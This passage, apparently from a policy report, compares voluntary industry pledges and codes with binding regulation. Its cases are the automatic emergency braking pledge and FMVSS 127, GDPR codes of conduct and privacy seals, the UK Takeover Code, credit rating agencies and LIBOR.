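In April 2023 the Commission proposed a rule that combined an emission limit with an early shutoff, closer to UL 2201 than to G300. It estimated that the rule would prevent about 2,100 deaths over 30 years. By the end of 2024, eighteen years after opening the proceeding, it hadn't adopted a rule. The voluntary standards probably added to the delay after 2018, because before the Commission could go ahead it had to work out how well each standard would perform and how many manufacturers would follow it. They can't explain the first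 twelve years, before they existed.

### The carmakers' braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. In September 2015, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, challenged carmakers to make it standard. By March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market had agreed (IIHS, 2016).

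They promised to fit the system to virtually all cars and light trucks of up to 8,500 pounds by 1 September 2022, and to trucks of up to 10,000 pounds three years later. "Virtually all" meant at least 95% of the vehicles each company built in the production year starting on that date.

The pledge's performance requirements were modest. The braking system had to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both tests. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the target could therefore pass. The pledge did not require the brakes to respond to pedestrians.

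Three consumer groups had already petitioned NHTSA for a binding rule in January 2016. They objected that nobody could enforce a pledge, and that this one set too low a standard for the technology. When the agency didn't answer, they sued. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, summed up their position as "Voluntary standards don't work" in Public Citizen's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition*.

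NHTSA rejected the petition in January 2017 and set out the case for pledges in its notice in the Federal Register (2017). A rule requires research, test procedures, public comment and time for manufacturers to prepare, and often takes six to ten years to reach all new vehicles. NHTSA estimated that a rule would make the brakes standard up to three years later than the pledge would, and possibly later still. IIHS calculated that having the brakes three years earlier would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

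The agency also worried that detailed requirements would hold back fast-changing software. It expected the pledge, together with safety ratings that reward better brakes, to bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule. It could still start a rulemaking if the pledge fell short.

### Did carmakers keep their promise?

All 20 automakers fulfilled their pledge to make automatic emergency braking nearly universal on light-duty vehicles, though several did so only near the deadline. In December 2020, IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported that ten companies had the technology on more than 95% of their vehicles and five had it on fewer than half. Two years later, IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) put the number that had met the target at 15. The other five met it in the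 production year that ended in August 2023, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

The table shows the percentage of light vehicles from five of the slower companies that had the brakes. NHTSA published the 2017 figures and IIHS published the later ones, which cover production years ending in August. The carmakers reported all the figures themselves.

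| Carmaker | 2017 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 20 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Maserati | 30 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Stellantis | 6 | 43 | 96 | 96 |

(The 2017 figure for Maserati includes Alfa Romeo, and the one for Stellantis refers to Fiat Chrysler, which later became part of it. Stellantis's 2023 figure repeats its 2022 report.)

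The jump in the last permitted year, from around 70% to more than 95% at four companies, suggests that the pledge's deadline mattered. Carmakers had other reasons to fit the brakes, but better safety ratings had been available for years, and the binding rule that Congress ordered NHTSA to write in November 2021 had no compliance date yet. Unlike the generator standards, the pledge also left little room for free-riding because it covered nearly the whole market.

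The number of injuries the pledge prevented is harder to establish. IIHS later raised its estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries prevented by 2025. This is a projection from research in which automatic braking halved rear-end crashes, and some cars would surely have had it without the pledge.

The pledge also let carmakers offset low rates of automatic braking in some types of vehicle with high rates in others. In 2023 General Motors met the 95% threshold for its whole range even though only 6% of its trucks and vans between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds had the brakes. These are among the vehicles most dangerous to other people on the road. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that Stellantis was the last company to meet the heavier-vehicle target, in the production year that ended in August 2026. Stellantis had fitted the brakes to all of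 its vehicles in that weight range, more than the pledge required.

The consumer groups were therefore wrong that carmakers would ignore an unenforceable promise, but their other objection, that the promise was too weak, proved much more accurate.

### The 2024 federal standard

About 90% of new light vehicles had automatic braking by 2022, according to NHTSA's 2024 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. But NHTSA found that the vast majority of crashes causing death, injury or property damage happened at speeds above 25 mph, the fastest speed tested under the industry pledge. It concluded that voluntary measures should "supplement rather than substitute for" federal standards.

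The new standard, FMVSS 127, requires much more than the pledge did. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead of it at speeds of up to 62 mph, whereas the pledge only required it to slow down. (NHTSA's 2023 proposal set the limit at 50 mph for tests in which the driver didn't brake.) The car must also avoid hitting pedestrians in tests by day and in the dark. The system has to apply the brakes at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce about 24,000 injuries a year. It gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply.

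Many carmakers did more than the pledge required. IIHS found in 2022 that most companies' standard systems earned its top rating for avoiding other vehicles, and that many could detect pedestrians. It also kept adding harder tests to the requirements for its awards, which gave companies a reason to improve. However, most pedestrian systems still worked poorly in the dark, when about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths occur, and companies could keep selling these systems without breaking the pledge.

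### The industry's lawsuit and the proposed delay

In June 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main trade association, asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard. It objected mainly to the "no contact" requirement. Its president called the standard "practically impossible with available technology" and pointed out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's own tests had met the stopping requirements. The Alliance also warned of dangerous side effects and preferred the European rule, which lets a car reduce the severity of a crash if it can't avoid one.

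NHTSA read the tests differently, noting that many cars from 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the vehicle and the pedestrian dummy, even at higher speeds than its earlier procedures used. Both readings can be true, because a car can pass many individual tests and still fail the complete standard. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified some requirements and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but refused the other requests.

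The Alliance sued in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025), it said that it still supported automatic braking, but it argued against the stricter rule by citing the pledge as proof of what carmakers had done voluntarily. It also said they had "already met" the pledge, although Stellantis had yet to complete the phase for heavier vehicles.

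The court put the case on hold in February 2025, before ruling on the merits, so that the new administration could review the standard, and the case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, although NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound final. Carmakers must still comply by 2029 unless NHTSA adopts the proposal. A bill in Congress, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, would write the 2029 deadline into statute.

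NHTSA says it extended the deadline for its automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule because 2025 models struggled in early tests to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it odd that the government is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking, while giving makers of ordinary cars more time to comply.

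### Did the pledge delay the law?

When carmakers made their pledge in 2016, NHTSA thought a binding requirement could realistically take effect in 2025 at the earliest. The actual requirement applies from 2029, or perhaps 2031. The pledge almost certainly caused some of that four-to-six-year delay, because the agency gave it as one of its main reasons for refusing to start a rulemaking in 2017.

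It may not account for all of them. NHTSA issued its refusal two days before a new president who had promised to cut regulation took office, so a rulemaking might well have stalled anyway. The agency also had other rules to write, including one on automatic braking for heavy trucks. A 2017 rule would probably have been weaker than the 2024 standard, because the technology was less mature.

For low-speed crashes between cars, the delay probably did little harm, and the industry's claim that its pledge brought safety sooner is convincing. The delay most hurt people the pledge didn't cover, especially pedestrians at night. Annual pedestrian deaths had risen from 4,302 in 2010 to 6,272 in 2019. Safety ratings encouraged carmakers to work on this problem, but pedestrians don't choose the cars that hit them, so buyers' demand for better ratings protects them less reliably. In 2024, NHTSA similarly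 doubted that automatic braking for pedestrians would spread as quickly as braking for other cars.

The 2025 test results also weaken one of NHTSA's 2017 arguments against a rule, which was that carmakers should be free to innovate. Nearly ten years later, the agency's administrator justified giving carmakers more time by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

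## What have approved codes and seals achieved in data protection?

The European Union tried to build outside checking into voluntary codes through its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. A regulator must approve a code, and an accredited body must monitor the private companies that follow it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* calls this system perhaps the closest precedent for the EU's AI code. American privacy seals and self-certification schemes are older, and some hardly checked their members.

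### From draft to approved code

The GDPR applies to nearly every kind of organisation, so it states most duties in general terms. A company must, for example, take "appropriate" measures to keep personal data secure. A code can spell out what that means for a cloud provider or a recruitment agency.

Under Article 40 of the GDPR, in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, a trade association or similar body drafts the code and submits it to a national data protection authority, which approves it if it complies with the GDPR and offers sufficient safeguards. If the code covers activities in several member states, the authority must first ask for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit. The European Commission can then give the code "general validity" across the Union, a phrase that the AI Act later borrowed. Under the GDPR, companies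 outside the regulation's reach can sign up to a code with this status in order to receive personal data from Europe.

In practice, private-sector codes need a monitoring body, although Article 41 says only that an accredited body "may" monitor compliance. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2021) requires one for every code that covers non-public organisations. To be accredited, the body must be independent, have enough expertise in the code's subject, and have procedures for checking members and handling complaints. If a member breaks the code, the body must act, suspending or excluding the member if necessary, and tell the authority what it has done. A body that neglects this duty can lose its accreditation or face a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its turnover, whichever is higher.

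Public bodies are exempt from the monitoring requirement, so a Danish code for parish church councils has no monitoring body. A monitoring body can be independent without being a separate company, as with the internal board that monitors the code of Austria's association of internet providers.

### What adherence earns a company

When a clinic stores patient records with a cloud provider, the clinic is the "controller", because it decides why and how to use the data, and the provider is its "processor". Article 28 lets the clinic use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. The provider can cite its adherence to an approved code as one "element" in demonstrating those guarantees, which may help it win the contract. Article 24 similarly lets controllers cite adherence as evidence, and Article 32 does the same for security measures.

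Following an approved code or holding a seal is evidence that a provider complies with the GDPR, but it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. If an employee of such a provider leaves patient records open to anyone on the internet, the data protection authority can still investigate, find a breach of the GDPR and order changes, and patients can claim compensation.

The authority can also still fine the provider. Under Article 83, adherence to a code is one of the factors an authority must consider when it decides whether to impose a fine and how large to make it. A good record under the code may reduce the fine. But the EDPB's guidelines on fines allow an authority to treat a failure to follow the code as an aggravating factor if the failure is directly relevant to the infringement. A provider that promised under the code to encrypt the records and didn't could therefore face a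 larger fine than if it had never joined.

Codes can also help companies that send personal data outside the EU. These transfers need legal safeguards, and under Article 46 a suitable code can supply them if the recipient makes "binding and enforceable commitments" to apply it (National Law Review, 2022). The EDPB finished its guidelines on such codes in February 2022. More than four years later, the EU Cloud CoC, the largest of the cloud codes, was still developing its module for transfers.

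### Two codes for cloud computing

The EU Cloud Code of Conduct covers all types of cloud service. Belgium's data protection authority approved it in May 2021 and accredited SCOPE Europe, a Brussels company, to monitor it. A provider first assesses its own service and explains how it meets the code's requirements. Independent monitoring, a complaints process and penalties then back up this self-assessment, according to SCOPE Europe's (2026) verification report on services from the software company Salesforce.

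In November 2026 the EU Cloud CoC's *List of adherent services* had 36 entries from 23 companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Alibaba Cloud. Of these, 33 were at compliance Level 2, where outside audits cover part of the code and SCOPE Europe also examines the provider's evidence. The other three were at Level 3, where outside audits cover the whole code. One entry can include many products, which is why SCOPE Europe's *Celebrating Achievements and Collaboration in 2025* (2025) reports more than 1,750 declared services.

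Providers have to renew their entries, usually every year, but an entry can stay on the list after its renewal date. The database company PingCAP had an entry due for renewal in August 2026 that was still listed in November, marked "Renewal in progress".

The second code, from the trade association CISPE, covers only cloud infrastructure, such as rented servers and storage. France's data protection authority approved it in June 2021. CISPE (2022) announced the first six companies to declare services under it, among them Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the French provider OVHcloud. The code goes beyond the GDPR in one respect by requiring that customers be able to choose to keep their data within the European Economic Area.

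CISPE also distinguishes between companies' own claims and verified ones. A service that only its provider has assessed appears in the public register as a "Candidate to the Code" for at most 12 months. Full membership requires written confirmation from one of three accredited bodies. One of the three, EY CertifyPoint, had audited 112 AWS services by May 2025, when AWS added ten more to the scope of its certification (AWS, 2025).

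Both codes therefore do some real screening, but their monitoring arrangements deserve some scepticism. EDPB's *Codes of conduct*, the official register, lists SCOPE Europe as both the owner of the EU Cloud Code and its monitoring body. SCOPE Europe is a subsidiary of SRIW, a German association for industry self-regulation whose members include SAP, and SAP has ten of the 36 entries. The Belgian authority accepted SCOPE Europe's independence when accrediting it, and the register shows no sign of favouritism. Still, SCOPE Europe promotes the code it monitors, so it has a reason to want many members.

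It is also hard to say whether the codes have made anyone's data safer. The registers list services that passed. Most of the companies on them are large enough to have passed similar audits before, so they might have protected data equally well without a code.

### Why there are so few codes

The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counted only two EU-wide codes, both for cloud services, and six national ones. By late 2026 the EDPB's register contained at least 27 codes, three of them EU-wide. The newest of those three covers companies that carry out clinical research.

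Much of this apparently rapid growth is probably not real, because several of the national codes in the register, including Italian ones on credit scoring and commercial information, already had accredited monitoring bodies before the Commission published its count. The register's total of 39 entries also overstates the number of codes, because it includes countries' rules for accrediting monitoring bodies.

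Even 27 is a small number for a law that covers almost the whole economy. Businesses told the Commission that the requirements were burdensome, especially having to set up an accredited monitoring body. They also complained that authorities were slow to approve codes and showed little interest in them. Some drafts waited while authorities discussed the same questions for their own guidelines.

SRIW's *GDPR's 5th Anniversary Resumée* (2023) adds that it can be unclear which country's authority should handle an EU-wide code. It also reports that Bitkom, a German technology association, tried to write a code on pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers so that data no longer point directly to a person), but the project stalled because the authorities disagreed.

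*Echoes of Synergy* (2024), by the monitoring body SCOPE Europe, argues that codes could be especially useful to small firms, which rarely have their own data protection experts. SRIW and SCOPE Europe earn their income from codes, so they have an interest in blaming procedure rather than weak demand. But the Commission heard much the same complaints from other businesses and agreed that authorities should set clear timelines for approval.

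Weak demand probably matters too. A company has to comply with the GDPR whether or not it joins a code, and joining means paying for a monitoring body to look for faults. In return it gets some useful evidence of compliance and perhaps a smaller fine. The Commission has also published free contract clauses for one common task, setting the terms between a controller and its processor, and small firms in particular have adopted them. Faster approval would make codes cheaper to create without adding much to the benefit of joining one.

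### The American safe harbour for children's privacy

US law offers companies a much larger reward for following an approved code. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. Industry groups can run their own compliance programmes if the FTC approves their rules, which must protect children at least as well as the FTC's own. The law then treats a company that follows an approved programme's rules as complying with COPPA's main requirements.

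Membership alone doesn't protect a company from the FTC, which can still pursue a member that breaks the programme's rules. But members that follow the rules are protected, which makes the programme an important gatekeeper. If its reviewers miss a hidden advertising tracker in a children's game, parents may trust the seal and the FTC may focus on other companies. The programme must review each member at least once a year, and the members pay its fees.

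The FTC had approved seven programmes by 2014. In 2021 its staff warned the technology company Aristotle International, which ran one of them, that it might not be monitoring members adequately. Aristotle withdrew after the FTC signalled that it would revoke the approval, and the agency took the programme off its list that August. This was the first removal in the two decades since the programmes began, and it left six. Companies that had relied on Aristotle's programme lost their special legal treatment.

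Other programmes besides Aristotle had problems too. In 2017 the seal company TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle claims by New York's attorney general that it had failed to check some children's websites properly for prohibited tracking. A year later, researchers led by Irwin Reyes published the results of automated tests on 5,855 free Android apps for children. They found potential violations of COPPA in a majority of the apps, and these were common even among apps that an approved programme had certified. Automated tests can't settle whether an app broke the law, but they can detect data leaving a phone, which an annual questionnaire may miss.

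The FTC tightened its oversight in 2025. Programmes must now publish a list of their members and the websites or apps they have certified, and update it every six months. Such a list would have made it easier to catch the games company Miniclip, which was expelled from one programme in 2015 but continued to claim membership for about four years. In their annual reports to the FTC, programmes must now also describe their business models, include complaints about members' violations and explain how they decide on discipline. From 2028 they must report every three years on the technology they use to assess members.

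These changes mostly help the FTC and the public to check the programmes. The programmes still check the companies, and members still pay them.

### False claims under the EU–US Safe Harbor

The EU–US Safe Harbor, which ran from 2000 to 2015, did even less to screen its members. European law restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and the United States had no general privacy statute. American companies could still receive European data if they declared to the US Department of Commerce that they followed seven privacy principles. They had to renew the declaration every year but could verify their own compliance. The FTC could treat a broken promise as deception.

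In 2008 the Australian consultancy Galexia checked the 1,597 entries on the Department of Commerce's list. After it removed duplicates and lapsed members, 1,109 remained, and only 348 of those met the scheme's basic requirements for enforcement and resolving disputes. Galexia also found 206 companies that falsely claimed on their websites to be members. By 2013 its count of false claims had risen to 427, and the European Commission estimated that about one in ten companies claiming membership was not a current member.

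Many of these companies had let their membership lapse. Some may have gone on protecting data as before, so the false claims are better evidence of poor supervision than of harm to individuals. But a customer who relied on such a claim had no assurance that anyone would hold the company to it.

The FTC brought about 40 cases under the scheme, the first in 2009. All but three, those against Google, Facebook and Myspace, concerned false claims of membership. The agency can prove such a claim false by comparing a company's website with the official list, but to show that a genuine member has misused data, it has to find out what happened inside the company. In most of the membership cases, the company only agreed not to make false claims again, since the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. The Google case led to a settlement, which the company was later penalized for violating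 through its tracking in Safari.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement in October 2015, mainly because the Commission had never properly established that American law protected Europeans' data, including from government surveillance. The Court accepted self-certification in principle, but said that such a system depends on effective ways of detecting and punishing violations.

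### Edelman's study of trust seals

None of this directly shows whether companies with a privacy seal behave better than companies without one. Edelman (2009) tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, using data on roughly half a million of the most visited websites. He looked at two American seals, one from TRUSTe and one from the Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine programme. Both programmes charged the sites they certified.

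To measure trustworthiness, Edelman used automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company that rated websites for safety. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Other tests covered scams, excessive pop-up adverts and links to bad sites.

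| Sites | Number tested | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is a sign of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal, although nearly 95% of the sites that carried it were trustworthy.

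BBBOnLine's members did better than average, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Three of the 287 members failed, compared with the roughly seven that would have failed if they had been no better than other sites.

Edelman found that the TRUSTe seal was still associated with untrustworthiness when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. He ran this comparison because complicated commercial sites can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests than a simple page of text, which alone might have explained the poor results of TRUSTe's members. The association was weaker but still statistically significant. It also remained after he controlled for a site's popularity and its type of web address.

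The seal seems to have lost value over time. When Edelman applied the SiteAdvisor ratings to old membership lists, he found that none of the 28 members in January 1998 were rated untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (These lists include sites outside the main comparison, so the last figure is lower than 5.4%.) He suggested that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which worse sites could then exploit until users noticed. However, he had to assume that sites rated untrustworthy at the end of the period had always been untrustworthy.

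TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy, and that it sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. This is a fair criticism. Edelman acknowledged that a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, but he argued that users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general, regardless of its actual terms. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

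TRUSTe also responded to some of Edelman's examples. Two of the four sites he had singled out were no longer in its programme, and it said that another had never been certified but had appeared on its customer list because of a database error. This may slightly weaken Edelman's data, but an error of that kind is awkward for a company whose business is telling the public which sites to trust.

The study shows which sites had the seal at a time when TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' own assessments, but it can't show that the seal made any site worse. Edelman's account of lax checking was supported in 2014, when TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013.

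### Screening members or only labelling them

Both programmes Edelman studied took money from the companies they certified, so that conflict of interest can't by itself explain why their results differed. The difference more likely came from their admission requirements. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it evaluated them in detail. A dishonest site would have found that process harder to pass than a self-assessment form.

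A seal programme also has to enforce its rules after admitting members. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and by its own account none required a member to change anything. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. When outsiders keep finding violations that a programme missed, it is hard to believe that it expels few members because it chose them well.

Government approval doesn't guarantee careful screening either, since the FTC had approved both Aristotle and TRUSTe to certify children's sites. The GDPR does more to make approval meaningful, because a monitoring body must report its sanctions to the data protection authority and can itself be fined. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict SCOPE Europe and its counterparts are. The EU Cloud Code's register lists only the services that passed, so it doesn't show how many providers applied and failed.

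Strict screening also limits a programme's size. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman checked, and applicants faced a backlog. It later closed the programme to newcomers, apparently because so few sites had joined. BBBOnLine also ran a separate "reliability" seal with about 50,000 members. It examined these members less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy.

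A programme that rejects careless companies makes its label more reliable, but the rejected companies may not improve. In Europe they must still comply with the GDPR, whereas most of the American websites that never sought a seal had no comparable privacy law to follow.

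## What happened to voluntary codes in finance?

In the City of London, the capital's financial district, anyone who defied the voluntary code on company takeovers could lose access to the stock market. That threat helped the code work for decades before it gained statutory backing in 2006. A website that lost its privacy seal, by contrast, could carry on much as before. Self-regulation of credit ratings and of LIBOR, a key interest rate, also had no such sanction, and governments replaced it with regulation in both cases after it failed.

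### The Takeover Code before 2006

A hostile takeover bid is an offer to buy a company's shares that its directors oppose. They may be protecting the company or just their jobs. In 1958 the directors of British Aluminium rejected one bidder without telling their shareholders, and agreed to issue a large block of new shares to another. The angry shareholders sold their shares to the rejected bidder, according to Armour and Skeel's *Who Writes the Rules for Hostile Takeovers?* (2007).

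The Governor of the Bank of England secretly invited groups representing banks, investors and the Stock Exchange to write guidelines, apparently partly to head off legislation. Their *Notes on Amalgamation of British Businesses* (1959) called for shareholders to decide whether to sell, with enough time and information to do so. But nobody had the job of settling disputes or punishing breaches. In 1967 the directors of Metal Industries issued shares to their preferred bidder after a rival bidder had already bought enough to take control. *The Economist* concluded that widespread evasion had made the Notes "a dead letter".

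The City tried again in March 1968 with the City Code on Takeovers and Mergers, which had ten general principles and 35 specific rules. One rule barred directors from frustrating a bid, for example by issuing new shares, without shareholder approval. A new Takeover Panel of nine part-time members from City institutions applied the Code, and it had to deal with 575 cases in its first year. After the Panel responded weakly to several well-known breaches, the government warned that it would legislate unless the Panel improved quickly.

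In 1969 the Panel gained full-time staff, an appeal committee and, most importantly, serious sanctions. The Stock Exchange could suspend or expel a company that broke the Code, and the Board of Trade, a government department, had similar power over licensed share dealers. Several trade associations agreed to discipline or even expel their members at the Panel's request. The Code was still voluntary in the sense that no statute required anyone to follow it, but some of its force came from a state licence that dealers couldn't work without.

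The Code's strictness is less surprising given that investors helped to draft it. It mostly restrains directors and bidders, which benefits investors as shareholders. *Corporate Law and Self-Regulation*, a study from the London School of Economics, uses the Code to challenge the standard view that self-regulation favours the people it regulates, and finds a more varied pattern of bias.

### Legal force for the rule-maker

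The Code gained statutory backing because of an EU directive on takeovers, not a scandal. Member states had to implement the directive by 20 May 2006. Temporary regulations met that deadline for the takeovers the directive covered, and the *Companies Act 2006* later extended the Panel's legal powers to all other takeovers.

Section 943 of the Act gives the Panel the power to make rules, including rules on anything the Code already covered. Parliament did not copy the Code itself into the Act, so the Panel can revise its rules, which now have legal force, without asking Parliament. According to *Part 28*, the official notes on this part of the Act, the Panel did not become a statutory body and kept considerable freedom over its own constitution and appointments.

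The Panel also kept its quick and flexible rulings. If a bidder thinks a company's directors are obstructing its offer, it can complain to the Panel's staff, who respond almost immediately and take hours rather than days on a difficult point. Either side can ask the Panel's Hearings Committee to review the staff's ruling, and can then appeal to an independent board. A ruling now binds the parties unless the committee or the board overturns it.

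Under section 944, the Panel can also waive or modify a rule in a particular case if it gives reasons. Anyone who acquires 30% of a company's voting rights, for example, must normally offer to buy all the other shares. That could deter an investor from rescuing a failing company with new money, so the Panel can waive the requirement in such cases. The Takeover Panel's *Miscellaneous Code amendments* (2022) proposed removing some of the limits on these waivers.

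Parliament took care to keep disputes out of court. Only the Panel can ask a judge to enforce its rules, and a breach doesn't invalidate a completed deal or let a losing bidder sue for breach of statutory duty. Courts can still review the Panel's decisions, but since a 1987 judgment they have generally waited until the bid is over. Otherwise, directors could use a weak lawsuit to delay a bid until the bidder gave up.

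Armour and Skeel found that only 2 of 187 hostile bids for British companies between 1990 and 2005 were litigated, compared with 106 of 312 in the United States. The Panel probably deserves much of the credit, although American law lets directors use many more defences, which gives the parties more to sue about. These figures predate the Act, so they describe the system Parliament was trying to preserve.

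The Act did give the Panel some new powers. The Panel can now demand documents from anyone involved in a takeover, whereas it previously relied on people outside financial regulation to cooperate voluntarily. It can also order compensation in some cases. Knowingly publishing an offer document that leaves out required information can now be a crime.

The Panel's most serious sanction is still an old one, known as "cold-shouldering". The Panel names a person as unlikely to follow the Code, and the rules of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then forbid regulated firms to act for that person in a takeover. The Panel rarely does this. In January 2017 it cold-shouldered two people who had systematically lied to its staff, and it had used the sanction only twice before, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2017). In July 2024 it cold-shouldered ten people in a single case, according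 to the FCA's *Statement on cold-shoulderings in the matter of MWB Group Holdings plc* (2024). Their exclusions range from one to five years, according to the FCA's letter *Statement Takeover Panel cold shoulderings July 2024* (2024).

Most of the Code's content survived the change, but legal status brought some new constraints. The Takeover Panel's *The Implementation of the Takeovers Directive* (2006) explains that the Panel could not amend any rule based on the directive while the temporary regulations were in force, because such regulations could not give it rule-making power. Those rules therefore could not change until the Act took over in April 2007. The Panel had also planned to define a "regulated market" by reference to an EU law "as amended or replaced from time to time", but it dropped those words on advice that they might give some of its rule-making power to someone else. A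 body using power from Parliament may not be able to adopt another body's future rules in the way a private club can.

### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agency that rates them, which gives the agency a reason to rate them generously. In December 2004 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are national regulators, published a code to manage this and other conflicts of interest. IOSCO asked agencies to shield their analysts from commercial pressure, publish information about their methods, and separate ratings from other business such as consultancy. It also asked each agency to write its own version of the code and explain any departure from IOSCO's. European regulators checked compliance every year, but they couldn't punish an agency for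 breaking the code.

From 2007, the agencies had to downgrade huge numbers of mortgage-backed investments that they had rated as very safe. International regulators concluded that poor ratings helped cause the financial crisis. IOSCO revised its code in May 2008, telling agencies, for example, to stop analysts from recommending how to design products that the agency would rate.

This didn't satisfy the European Commission, which proposed a regulation that November. The Commission argued that voluntary compliance with the IOSCO code did not seem to offer an "adequate, reliable solution". Individual agencies had promised reforms, but the Commission thought that separate promises would not create a level playing field across the market.

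The EU adopted the regulation in September 2009. Much of its substance came from the revised IOSCO code, which the Commission had treated as its benchmark, but agencies now had to register and submit to supervision, and could be penalised for breaking the rules. Some requirements also became stricter. The 2004 code had asked agencies to keep consultancy separate from ratings, while the regulation banned them from advising the companies they rated on matters such as corporate structure or assets. A new EU authority, ESMA, took over supervision in 2011, and EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2011)747* records that the Commission was already proposing further changes to the regulation that year.

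The code probably required too little to have prevented the bad ratings, even if the same text had been law in 2004. Many of them came from models that greatly underestimated how many homeowners might default at once, and an agency could use such a model while following every procedure in the code. Enforcement stopped agencies from ignoring the code, but the regulation left the main conflict of interest in place, since issuers still usually pay for their ratings.

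### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Every working day, each bank on a panel told the British Bankers' Association (BBA) what rate it thought it would have to pay. On a panel of 16 banks, the calculation left out the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the rest. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, loans and other contracts worth about $550 trillion relied on LIBOR.

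The banks had a lot to gain from a false answer. Suppose a bank held contracts that paid it LIBOR on £10 billion. If its answer helped to raise the rate by 0.01 percentage points, it would earn an extra £250,000 every three months. Each bank's answer was an estimate, so outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong. During the financial crisis, some banks also gave low figures to look healthier than they were.

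The BBA was the banks' own trade association, and nobody else was clearly responsible for checking the answers. The FSA, the financial regulator at the time, noted in an internal audit that neither contributing to LIBOR nor administering it was a regulated activity.

In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay £290 million in penalties to British and American regulators for trying to manipulate LIBOR and a similar European rate. The government asked Martin Wheatley, a managing director at the FSA, to investigate. That September the Wheatley Review (2012) recommended statutory regulation, tougher sanctions and new institutions to run LIBOR. Greg Clark, a minister, said in HM Treasury's *Independent review into LIBOR published* that the report made clear that "the self-regulation of LIBOR has failed".

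The government accepted that the BBA should stop running LIBOR (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 17th October 2012*, 2012). It also planned to let the regulator require banks to contribute, because they might otherwise leave the panel to avoid the new risks. From April 2013, contributing to and administering LIBOR were regulated activities, and deliberately misleading the people who set the rate was a specific crime. By the time a new administrator took over in 2014, the number of rates published each day had fallen from 150 to 35, and banks had to base their submissions on real transactions where they could.

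Banks often couldn't base their LIBOR estimates on real transactions, because they had largely stopped making the kind of loan that LIBOR was meant to measure. Legal penalties for dishonest estimates couldn't bring those loans back. In 2017 the regulator said it would not compel banks to submit estimates after 2021, and the last LIBOR rates ended in September 2024. Rates based on actual overnight lending have mostly replaced them.

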